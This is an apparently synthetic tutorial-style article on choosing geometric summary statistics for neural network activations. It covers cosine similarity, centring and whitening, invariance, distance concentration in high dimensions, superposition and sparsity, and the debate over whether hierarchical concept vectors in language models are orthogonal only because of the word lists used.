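# Choosing geometric summary statistics for neural network representations

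## What a geometric summary statistic keeps and discards

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers on the way to its output. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space. A geometric summary statistic is a quantity that describes the resulting cloud of points, such as how far apart the points lie, how strongly they crowd in one direction, how many dimensions they fill, or how similarly another network arranges the same inputs. Many come from classical multivariate statistics and from neuroscience, where the points represent brain recordings.

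Geometric summary statistics are computed from a matrix of activations. Each layer of a network consists of units, and each unit outputs one number, its activation, for a given input. Running n inputs through the network and recording a layer of d units gives the activation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each row is an activation vector, and the rows together are the layer's representation of those inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, uses this layout. Some papers transpose it, which changes their formulas.

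In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the rows usually stand for tokens, the words or word fragments that the model splits text into. The model starts with one vector per token, and each layer computes an output from that vector and adds it back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

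### Four points in two dimensions

A two-unit layer and four inputs are enough to define the basic quantities. Let their activation vectors be A = (5, 5), B = (1, 3), C = (4, 6) and D = (2, 2).

The mean activation vector is the average of each column, here (3, 4). The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the mean has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference. For A and B, the difference is (4, 2) and the distance is √20 ≈ 4.47. The inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries, which for A and B is 5·1 + 5·3 = 20. The inner product of two vectors scales with their lengths. Cosine similarity divides it by both norms so that only the angle matters, which for A and B gives 20 / (7.07 × 3.16) ≈ 0.89. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are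 at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A and D have a cosine of exactly 1 although they are 4.24 apart, because (5, 5) and (2, 2) lie on the same ray from the origin.

Centring subtracts the mean from every row. The points become A = (2, 1), B = (−2, −1), C = (1, 2) and D = (−1, −2). The distances between points stay the same because every point moves by the same amount. The cosines change because they depend on angles measured from the origin, and centring moves the mean of the points to the origin.

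The covariance matrix records how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. Each diagonal entry is a unit's variance, the average squared deviation from its mean, which is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5 for both units. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the two units' deviations, (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. This is positive, so the units rise and fall together and the cloud of points stretches along (1, 1). The principal components are the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Here they are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), which is 4.5 times the original vector. This factor is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance along that direction. The other eigenvalue is 0.5. The list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum, and here the first direction accounts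 for 90% of the variance.

After centring, whitening divides each point's coordinate along each principal axis by the square root of that axis's eigenvalue, so that every direction has variance 1. In the new coordinates, A is (1, 1), B is (−1, −1), C is (1, −1) and D is (−1, 1). The stretched cloud has become a square, and the direction that held a tenth of the variance now holds half.

| Pair | Cosine, raw | Cosine, centred | Cosine, whitened | Distance, raw or centred | Distance, whitened |
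|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.89 | −1 | −1 | 4.47 | 2.83 |
| A and C | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |
| A and D | 1 | −0.80 | 0 | 4.24 | 2 |

A and D point the same way under raw cosine similarity, in nearly opposite directions after centring, and at right angles after whitening. All three results are correct. The raw cosine compares the vectors as measured from the layer's zero point, the centred cosine compares their differences from the mean activation, and the whitened cosine compares those differences relative to the spread of the activations in each direction. If a paper reports "cosine similarity" without naming the preprocessing, readers can't tell which of the three it used.

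### Why anyone summarises

A layer of 4,096 units produces about four million numbers for a thousand inputs, and a plot can show only two or three of the 4,096 dimensions. Comparing two networks is harder still, because training gives unit 17 of one network no particular relation to unit 17 of the other. Subtracting one activation matrix from the other is therefore meaningless, even when their widths match. Both networks receive the same inputs, and each row of an activation matrix corresponds to one input, so a comparison can start from relations among the rows.

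Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, describe summaries that discard progressively more detail. The matrix of distances between every pair of inputs (499,500 distances for a thousand inputs) discards the role of each unit. A neighbour graph also discards the distances and records only whether two inputs lie closer than some threshold. Lin and Kriegeskorte argue that large distances may vary between individuals without consequence, because moving two stimuli further apart gains nothing once a network or brain area can tell them apart perfectly, and that very small distances are mostly measurement noise. In their simulations and brain scans, statistics that compressed both large and very small distances did about as well as the full distances at matching corresponding layers and brain regions.

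Brevity is a weak requirement for a summary statistic. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, a 2025 perspective article on neural data, also requires that the statistics be enough to predict the network's performance as it learns. Its simplest case is a perceptron, a one-unit classifier, learning from random inputs labelled by another perceptron. However many weights the learner has, its error on new data depends only on the squared length of its weight vector and the overlap of that vector with the labeller's. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for the average cosine or the effective dimension of a large language model's layer.

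### Invariance

An invariance of a statistic is a change to the representation that does not alter the statistic's value. A statistic T is invariant to rotation if T(XR) = T(X) for every rotation matrix R. A score s(X, Y) that compares two representations is invariant to rotation if it stays the same when each representation is rotated separately. "Rotation" here means any orthogonal transformation, including reflections and reorderings of the units, all of which preserve distances and angles.

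The quantities defined so far differ sharply in what they disregard. The last column of the table refers to any invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions and squeeze others.

| Quantity | Shift of all points | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of one unit | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Inner product | changes | same | changes | changes |
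| Euclidean distance | same | same | changes | changes |
| Cosine | changes | same | same | changes |
| Cosine after centring | same | same | same | changes |
| Eigenvalues | same | same | changes | changes |
| Eigenvalues as shares of the total | same | same | same | changes |
| Cosine after centring and whitening | same | same | same | same |

Preprocessing is therefore part of the statistic. Uniform scaling matters in practice because residual stream vectors get longer with depth, which puts raw distances from early and late layers on different scales. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) collects measurements indicating that this growth is exponential in several language models.

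The case for ignoring rotation is that transformer layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, so one can rotate the stream, rotate those matrices to compensate, and get the same outputs. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this on a 200-million-parameter model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* and found only tiny changes in its prediction error. RMSNorm, which rescales each vector by the root mean square of its entries, permits any rotation, but LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, so it permits only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place.

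Trained models do not use their coordinates evenly. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their model reached extreme values. They tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimiser, which rescales updates separately for each coordinate. A rotation-invariant statistic discards which coordinates these are. That information matters for studying the outliers, but not for determining what function the network computes.

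A statistic can mislead users who don't realize that it depends on the coordinates. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, examines parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components to keep. It shuffles each column of X independently, which breaks the links between units, and keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed those of the shuffled data. On average, shuffling preserves the diagonal of the covariance matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the four-point example, this average reference has eigenvalues 2.5 and 2.5, so the leading component, with eigenvalue 4.5, is kept. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees aligns its long axis with the first coordinate. The eigenvalues of the data are still 4.5 and 0.5, but the units' variances, and therefore the reference eigenvalues, are now also 4.5 and 0.5, so no component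 is kept.

Karasan rotated the internal coordinates of five small language models without changing their outputs. In a control on four of the models, the spectrum stayed exactly the same, but the component count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 text passages. In the full pipeline, the count typically shifted by only 2 components out of about 39, but a yes-or-no judgement based on it, whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer, flipped in 26% of cases in the median comparison. Repeating the shuffles with a new random seed and no rotation flipped none of 1,200 judgements.

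A statistic can also be designed to ignore every invertible linear map. If a layer feeds straight into a weight matrix, that matrix can absorb the inverse of the map and the output stays the same. Raghu and colleagues argued for this wider invariance in 2017. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) rejected it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, partly because they proved that such a measure gives the same score to every full-rank representation once the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. For example, any three points in the plane that do not lie on one line form an equilateral triangle after centring and whitening, whatever triangle they formed before. A layer with 4,096 units has the same problem when it is measured on 4,096 or fewer inputs.

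Their other objection is that a fully invariant measure discards the sizes of the directions, which carry information. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large principal components. In a transformer, the next layer's weights cannot always exactly undo a stretch along some directions, because the stretch changes the root mean square by which RMSNorm divides.

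Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, is closer to Raghu's position. He inserted an invertible map into small trained image classifiers and let the final layer undo it. Predictions were identical, but cosines between activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average in a network for handwritten digits and by 0.05 in one for small photographs. The lists of ten nearest neighbours had an overlap of 0.72, measured as the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both lists. Cain interprets this as 28% of neighbours changing, but an overlap of 0.72 on this measure means that each input kept roughly eight of its ten neighbours. The sizes of these changes depend on the map he chose, and training does not insert such maps at random. His result is evidence against inferring what a network computes from cosines alone. It does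 not settle whether the cosines that training produces are regular enough to be worth describing, though the evidence from Kornblith and colleagues suggests that they often are.

Rotation invariance can also be too narrow. Two representations have the same matrix of inner products exactly when one is a rotation of the other, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, construct equivalent codes that are not rotations of each other. In one example, four units respond to directions on a circle, with their preferred directions a quarter-turn apart. If all four preferences turn by the same angle, a linear readout still recovers every stimulus perfectly, but the cosine between the responses to two stimuli a quarter-turn apart ranges from 0 to 0.5, depending on that angle. As they note, whether a statistic should reflect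 this difference depends on the scientific goal.

### Four kinds of statistic

Statistics of location and angle, such as the mean, the norm and the average cosine, are meant to show where the cloud sits and whether its vectors point the same way. They are the most sensitive to centring.

Measures of global dimension, such as the participation ratio, reduce the spectrum to one number for how many directions carry the variance. Measures of local dimension count the coordinates needed to describe movement within a small neighbourhood of the cloud. Points spread evenly around a circle have a global dimension of two, because their two eigenvalues are equal, but a local dimension of one. Global and local measures can also differ in trained networks. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) describes two networks, trained on the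 same task in different regimes, whose activations look alike in a plot of principal components but differ in the distances along the curved surface that the points form.

Similarity measures such as CKA, RSA and Procrustes are meant to test whether two activation matrices arrange the same inputs in the same way. Each row must represent the same input in both matrices, but for CKA and RSA the columns can differ in number and meaning.

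## How distance, angle and spread behave in thousands of dimensions

The squared norm of a vector, the squared distance between two vectors and their inner product are all sums with one term per coordinate. In the two-unit example, either of the two terms could dominate. In a layer of 4,096 units, if the terms are independent and of similar size, their fluctuations mostly cancel, and norms, distances and angles come out nearly the same for every vector or pair of vectors.

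### Sums of many independent terms

The sum of d independent terms, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, has mean dμ. Variances of independent terms add, so the sum has variance dσ² and standard deviation σ√d. The spread relative to the mean is σ/(μ√d), which shrinks as d grows.

The simplest case is the standard Gaussian cloud, in which each coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its covariance matrix is the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its variance is the same in every direction.

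Let d = 4,096. A squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared norm has mean 4,096 and standard deviation √8,192 ≈ 90.5. The norm is therefore close to √4,096 = 64. A small change in the squared norm changes the norm by approximately that amount divided by twice the norm, so the standard deviation of the norm is 90.5/128 ≈ 0.7.

Each coordinate of the difference between two samples has variance 2. The squared distance has mean 8,192 and standard deviation 181, so the distance is about 90.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The inner product is the sum of 4,096 products, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so its standard deviation is 64. The product of the two norms is about 4,096, so the cosine has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/64, or 0.016. A typical pair is therefore within one degree of a right angle.

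| Mean ± standard deviation | d = 3 | d = 100 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 1.6 ± 0.7 | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 64.0 ± 0.7 |
| Distance between two samples | 2.3 ± 1.0 | 14.1 ± 1.0 | 90.5 ± 1.0 |
| Cosine of two samples | 0 ± 0.58 | 0 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.016 |
| Norm of the midpoint of two samples | 1.1 ± 0.5 | 7.1 ± 0.5 | 45.3 ± 0.5 |

As the dimension d increases from 3 to 4,096, the norm of a Gaussian sample grows with √d, but the absolute spread of the norm hardly changes. As a result, nearly all samples in 4,096 dimensions lie in a thin shell, whereas a Gaussian cloud in three dimensions is a ball that is thickest in the middle.

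Almost no samples fall near the center, even though the Gaussian's density is highest there. Density is probability per unit of volume, and halving the radius of a ball in 4,096 dimensions divides its volume by 2 to the power 4,096. The probability of a given norm is the density multiplied by the volume at that norm, and this product peaks near 64.

The midpoint of two samples has a norm of about √2,048 ≈ 45.3, because averaging two independent coordinates halves their variance. The density there is far higher than at either sample, yet the chance that a new sample has a norm that small is below 10⁻¹⁷¹. The mean of 100 samples has a norm of about 6.4. Interpolating between vectors or averaging them in a cloud of this kind therefore produces points in regions where the vectors themselves almost never occur.

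### When distances lose contrast, and when they keep it

Database researchers encountered this concentration of distances in similarity search, where a program represents an image by a long vector and looks for the nearest stored vector. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved a general version for a fixed number of stored points and a query chosen independently of them. Suppose the distance from query to point, raised to some fixed positive power and divided by its mean, has a variance that goes to zero as the dimension grows. Then, for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest approaches 1. In their simulation with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in twenty.

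*On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) derives the rate for the stricter case where every coordinate is drawn independently from the same distribution. It covers distances that add up the kth powers of the coordinate differences and take the kth root, so k = 1 gives the Manhattan distance and k = 2 the Euclidean. With the query at the origin, the gap between the farthest and nearest points scales as d^(1/k − 1/2). For Euclidean distance the exponent is zero, which is why the spread of 0.7 in the table doesn't change with dimension. The gap divided by the nearest distance falls as 1/√d for every k.

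Aggarwal and colleagues recommend the Manhattan distance because its relative contrast has a larger constant factor. With ten points drawn uniformly in 20 dimensions, it gave more contrast than the Euclidean distance in 97.1% of trials. Its drawback for neural activations is that, unlike the Euclidean distance, it changes when the activations are rotated. More contrast also doesn't guarantee that the nearest point is the most similar one in any useful sense.

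The theorem can apply to activations even though they are not independent across units. Beyer and colleagues simulated data in which each coordinate equals half the previous one plus fresh noise, so that every pair of coordinates is correlated. The contrast fell almost exactly as it did for independent coordinates. When they instead made every coordinate a fixed mixture of the same two random numbers, the contrast stayed at its two-dimensional level however many coordinates they added.

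For Gaussian clouds the spectrum shows where the line falls. If the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the squared distance between two samples has mean 2Σλ and variance 8Σλ², so its variance relative to its squared mean is

2 Σλ² / (Σλ)².

When the eigenvalues are equal, this ratio is 2/d, which approaches zero as d grows. If instead every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.3, one direction holds about 30% of the variance however large d is. The ratio then never falls below 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, and distances keep varying by roughly a fifth of their size. Distances therefore do not concentrate when correlations put a fixed share of the variance into a few directions. If correlations only link each coordinate to its neighbours, the variance stays spread over many directions and distances still concentrate.

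Between these cases, the theorem can hold but be of little use for an actual layer. In one of Beyer and colleagues' examples, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. This example satisfies their condition, but at d = 4,096 its distances still vary by about 10%, as much as in a cloud with equal variance in just 48 directions. With eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, distances never concentrate. The eigenvalues also determine how widely cosines scatter, so the standard deviation of 1/64 holds only for a cloud with equal variance in all 4,096 directions.

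Distance can also remain informative when the data form several tight clusters. If a query is sure to fall inside one of them, that cluster is clearly nearer than the rest, though its members remain hard to rank by distance.

Data with low distance contrast can still be informative. If two standard Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions have centres 20 apart, pairs of points within a cloud are 90.5 apart on average, and pairs across clouds are √(8,192 + 400) ≈ 92.7 apart. The difference is only 2.4% because the distance includes noise from the 4,095 directions in which the clouds don't differ. Along the line joining the centres, however, the clouds are 20 standard deviations apart, so a linear classifier would separate them with essentially no error.

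### Many directions at nearly right angles

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions at exact right angles to one another, but when d is large it has room for far more that are within a small tolerance of right angles. For two random directions, the chance that their cosine lies beyond ±ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), which is about 2.6 in a billion when d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1.

A set of 390 million random directions contains about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ pairs. On average, at most about 195 million of these pairs fall outside the tolerance. Removing one direction from each of them leaves about 195 million directions, all within 6 degrees of a right angle to each other. This number grows exponentially with the dimension d, so doubling d to 8,192 raises it to about 10¹⁷.

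Many interpretability researchers suspect that language models use this room. In their view, a feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text mentions dogs, and the network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores many more features than it has dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that theories for networks with many features treat these directions as nearly orthogonal and use their overlaps to derive a loss inversely proportional to the layer's width. The mean squared cosine between random directions in d dimensions is 1/d, so it scales the same way.

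Even when a space has room for all the feature directions, small overlaps between them add up when several features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate the effect in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Let the activation vector be the sum of zⱼaⱼ over all features, where zⱼ is the strength of feature j and aⱼ is its direction. A linear probe estimates the strength of feature i by taking the inner product of the activation vector with a probe vector bᵢ. This gives the sum of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over all j, in which every term with j ≠ i is interference. If at most k features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, and every unwanted overlap is below ε/k, the total error stays below ε.

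Random directions meet this requirement for m features once d is of the order of k² log m. Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement does much better with linear probes. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with width, but doubling k, the number active together, requires about four times the width. In 4,096 dimensions with 100 active features, overlaps of 1/64 with random signs produce an error of about 0.16. If all the signs agreed, the error would be 1.6, larger than the feature.

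In thousands of dimensions, even a small cosine can be statistically significant. A cosine of 0.05 corresponds to only 0.25% of the squared length, but for random directions in 4,096 dimensions it is 3.2 standard deviations from zero, and only about one pair in 700 has a cosine at least this large in magnitude. Significance also depends on how many pairs the researcher searched, since the largest of the 499,500 cosines among a thousand random vectors will be around 0.075. Small cosines can also add up. A vector with a cosine of just 0.1 to each of 100 mutually orthogonal directions lies entirely in the space they span, because the squared cosines sum to 1. Near-orthogonality by itself is weak evidence that a network has separated two concepts, since random directions are also nearly orthogonal.

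A large cosine between feature directions is easy to misread, because linear probes can still separate the features. The probe bᵢ for feature i should be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features, but the feature directions themselves may overlap heavily. For example, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, yet the probes b₁ = (1, −4/3) and b₂ = (0, 5/3) recover both feature strengths exactly. These probes are longer than the feature directions, so they amplify noise by a factor of 5/3.

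### Two clouds with the same covariance

The calculations so far used means and variances, but clouds with the same mean and covariance can have different shapes. In d = 100, for example, a standard Gaussian has the same mean and covariance as a cloud built by placing each point at +10 or −10, with equal chance, on a randomly chosen coordinate axis.

In the second cloud, a given coordinate is nonzero one time in a hundred, and its square is then 100, so its variance is 1. Two different coordinates are never nonzero together, so their covariance is 0. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity, as for the Gaussian. The squared cosine between two samples is 1 if they share an axis, which happens with probability 1/100, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is therefore 0.01, also as for the Gaussian.

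| | Standard Gaussian | Points at ±10 on one axis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance | identity | identity |
| Norm | 10.0 ± 0.7 | exactly 10 |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Root mean square distance | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Mean fourth power of a coordinate | 3 | 100 |
| Possible points | a continuum | 200 |

Every statistic that depends only on the spectrum has the same value for both clouds. The participation ratio and the effective rank, for example, are both 100. But the clouds differ in nearest-neighbour distance. Among a thousand samples from each, a point in the second cloud has about five exact copies, so its nearest neighbour is usually at distance zero, while a Gaussian sample's nearest neighbour is at a distance of roughly 11.

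The fourth power in the table also separates them, but only because the table uses the axes the points lie on. If the 200 points are projected onto a random direction, each lands at ±10 times one entry of that direction, and those entries are close to Gaussian. The mean fourth power along a typical random direction is about 2.94, against 3 for the true Gaussian. Principal components do not help, because with equal eigenvalues any set of perpendicular axes is as good as any other. Finding the structure requires a search for the rotation that makes the projections least Gaussian.

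Independent component analysis is such a search. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied it to embeddings, the vectors that models use to represent words or images. They first whitened the embeddings, which removes correlations and differences in variance, and then rotated them. The resulting axes were far less Gaussian than principal components, and many had a readable meaning. For example, the vector for "ferrari" had large values on an axis for cars and on one for Italian things. The axes matched well across separately trained embeddings for seven languages, and between word vectors and BERT, an older language model. Yamagiwa and colleagues describe the shape of the embeddings as spiky. They did not test the residual streams of current large language models.

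### Are activations spiky?

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, has used the same word for the activation space of language models. He argues from the superposition hypothesis and the premise that only a few features are active on any input. If exactly k of m features are active, the activation vector lies in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by their directions. The cloud is then a union of such subspaces with empty space between them. For example, eight directions in three dimensions, with two active at a time, give 28 planes through the origin, and nearly every point in space lies on none of them. The cloud of 200 points is the case where one feature of fixed strength is active.

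The cloud is spikier when fewer features are active relative to the dimension. With 100 orthogonal features of equal strength and k active, each with a random sign and scaled to keep the variance at 1, the mean fourth power along a feature axis is 100/k. This is 100 for one active feature, 10 for ten, and about 3, the Gaussian value, for 33.

Heimersheim himself points out that, on this picture, a probe for an inactive feature should return only interference noise, but in practice probes often return sizeable scores on most tokens. The picture also depends on the superposition hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that superposition in large language models has not been established as a fact.

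*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, an interim report by Heimersheim, compares two clouds of vectors: real activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small, and artificial ones drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Heimersheim moved vectors from both clouds in random directions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions barely changed until a real activation had turned by about 40 degrees, but they changed immediately for the Gaussian samples. The network is therefore sensitive to some property of its activations that the mean and covariance don't capture. It is less clear whether that property is sparsity, and Heimersheim concedes that the result may only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unfamiliar inputs.

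Distinct regions would also produce plateaus. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions where small changes in activations barely affect the output, while at the regions' borders they affect it strongly. The regions became sharper with training and with model size. *Activation plateaus* describes how, as one input's activations are gradually moved to another's, the output can change little for most of the way and then switch abruptly. A cloud of separate clumps fits these findings about as well as a union of subspaces.

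More direct tests use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. These autoencoders often recover over 90% of the variance, but a high share of explained variance does not distinguish sparse sums of features from clusters. In *stefanhex's shortform*, Heimersheim replaced each activation vector in Pythia-70M, a small language model, with the nearest of several thousand cluster centres. This alone explained 72 to 87% of the variance, though the better autoencoders explained more.

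A harder test is to build activations from the dictionary. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that vectors built this way had weaker plateaus than real activations, and concludes that real activations are more than a "bag" of dictionary entries. Either the entries are not the model's true features, or the features combine by rules that the simple picture omits.

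The most favourable evidence for the few-features premise comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of fixed features, then under suitable conditions a small dictionary recovers the most common features, and larger dictionaries keep those and add more. They tested this on two large embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the entries in the dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger ones. Between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, 26 to 59% of entries matched. For principal components the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%, so covariance alone does not explain the agreement. These results make the premise more credible for these models, which turn a whole text into one vector. It may not hold as well for the residual stream of a generative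 model, which has a vector for each token.

Even if representations are sparse sums of features, the features themselves may have geometric structure. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) models a feature as a subspace of several dimensions instead of a single direction. In a known example, the vectors for the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that a sparse sum of features does not explain that order.

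## Patterns that random data also show: orthogonality, simplices and curves

A right angle between two concepts in a language model is evidence of structure only if random data would give a different result. The same is true of simplices and smooth curves. This comparison is easy to get wrong, as a dispute over nested categories such as "mammal" and "animal" shows.

### Estimating a concept vector

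Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, study the last step of a language model, where the model has one vector for the text so far and an unembedding matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the text vector, and the probability that the token comes next is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Adding a vector v to the text vector therefore changes the log odds between two tokens by the inner product of v with the difference between their vectors.

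Park and colleagues centre and whiten the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Gemma-2B, their main model, has 256,000 of these vectors in 2,048 dimensions. They then take a list of words for each concept from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations, so the list for "animal" includes every word on the list for "mammal". They keep the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that have at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

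In their definition, adding a concept's vector must make the concept more likely and leave everything else alone, including choices within the concept. Adding the "animal" vector may not favour "cat" over "dog". Every animal word must then have the same inner product with the "animal" vector, and every other word must have an inner product of zero. If vectors with these properties exist, several right angles follow:

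- "animal" is orthogonal to "mammal" − "animal"
- "animal" is orthogonal to "mammal" − "bird"
- "animal" − "plant" is orthogonal to "mammal" − "bird".

The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a component at a right angle to it. A further result is that if the model can produce every mix of probabilities over k alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, their vectors are the corners of a simplex (a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four).

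Trained vectors can meet these conditions only approximately, so Park and colleagues estimate each concept vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis. They choose a direction along which the listed words have nearly equal coordinates that are far from zero, and set the vector's length to the average of those coordinates. The result is close to the plain average of the listed words' vectors.

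The figures match the theory. The mammal, bird and fish words form separate groups near the corners of a triangle when projected onto two or three concept vectors. Across the WordNet nouns, the cosine between a parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector is close to 0. In a test that the paper calls an intervention, adding the normalised plant-to-animal direction raises the log odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.1 on average, but changes the log odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by only −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The paper notes that the change for a given pair of words is the same for every text, because it equals an inner product with unembedding vectors. The table therefore restates the geometry of those vectors and adds no independent evidence about the rest of the network.

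### The same plots from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on word lists that should not fit the theory (*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ICLR blog track, 2025). One set contained emotions, including the opposites joy and sadness, and another contained nonsense categories, such as one with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". They also replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one. The right angles and simplices appeared every time, and they concluded that the original results were trivial consequences of whitening and high dimension.

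A calculation with random vectors explains the plots. If the whitened vectors are samples from a standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions, the average of the vectors for 50 randomly chosen words has a squared length of about 2,048/50 ≈ 41. Each of the 50 words has an inner product of about 41 with this average, because its own vector makes up a fiftieth of it. For any other word, the inner product has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 6.4. Dividing by 41 puts the 50 words near 1 and all others near 0, both with a spread of about 0.16. The theory predicts this separation for a real concept, but here it arises only because the 50 words helped to define the axis. A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* made the same observation about the animal plot, where the mammal words were also used to define the "animal" axis.

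Golechha and colleagues' own argument starts from whitening. If the vocabulary has no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal, whatever they were before. Take six tokens, a to f, put a, b and c in one category, and make a, b and c subcategories with one token each. The category vector is the average (a + b + c)/3. With unit vectors, its inner product with a is 1/3, and its squared length is also 1/3, so it is exactly orthogonal to a − (a + b + c)/3. The other relations hold too, for any grouping of the letters. (The post writes the category vector as a sum, which would give 1 − 3 = −2 for this relation. The average has the length that Park and colleagues' scaling requires.)

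Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues therefore rely on the fact that random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with cosines on the order of 1/√2,048 ≈ 0.022. Trained vectors are not random, but whitening makes the average pair similarly close to orthogonal. Whitened vectors have variance 1 in every direction, so their mean squared inner product with any unit vector is 1. Their squared norms average 2,048, so a typical squared cosine is about 1/2,048.

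This guarantee holds only on average over the whole vocabulary. Pairs drawn from two hundred animal words make up fewer than one in a million of all token pairs, so those words could all point in nearly the same direction and the guarantee would still hold. Whitening therefore does not determine whether animal words form a cluster.

### Nested word lists and the later controls

In random data, the right angle between a parent and the difference "child minus parent" comes from the nested word lists. Near-orthogonality alone does not explain it. If c and q are independent random vectors of equal length, the cosine between c − q and q is about −0.71, because q appears in both.

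Suppose the parent's list contains 200 words, including the child's 50, and all the word vectors are noise. The squared length of the parent's average is 2,048/200 = 10.24. Only the 50 shared words contribute much to the inner product of the two averages, which is 50 × 2,048/(50 × 200) = 10.24. The inner product of child − parent with parent is therefore 10.24 − 10.24 = 0. Parent and child also have a cosine of 0.5, even though the word vectors carry no meaning.

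Park conceded in an online reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. The second version of Park and colleagues' paper adds controls and gives a general form of this derivation. One control replaces each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moves far from 0. Park takes this as evidence that the right angle is not just a product of high dimension. But a random parent also removes the overlap between the word lists, which would move the cosine away from 0 in the same way even if the vectors were independent noise.

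Another control shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words and leaves the lists unchanged. The right angles remain, as the calculation predicts. To remove the effect of nesting, Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of the words in its list. The cosines stayed near 0 for the trained vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

Sampling noise accounts for the cosine of −0.2. The parent's average now comes from 140 words, and its squared length rises to 14.6. Its inner product with the child's average stays at 10.2, because the two samples share only 24.5 words on average. This difference gives a cosine of −0.16 when the parent has four times as many words as the child, and −0.24 when it has twice as many. In the trained matrix, the most natural explanation for the missing shift is a component shared by all animal words, which adds equally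 to the squared length and the inner product and makes the sampling noise small by comparison.

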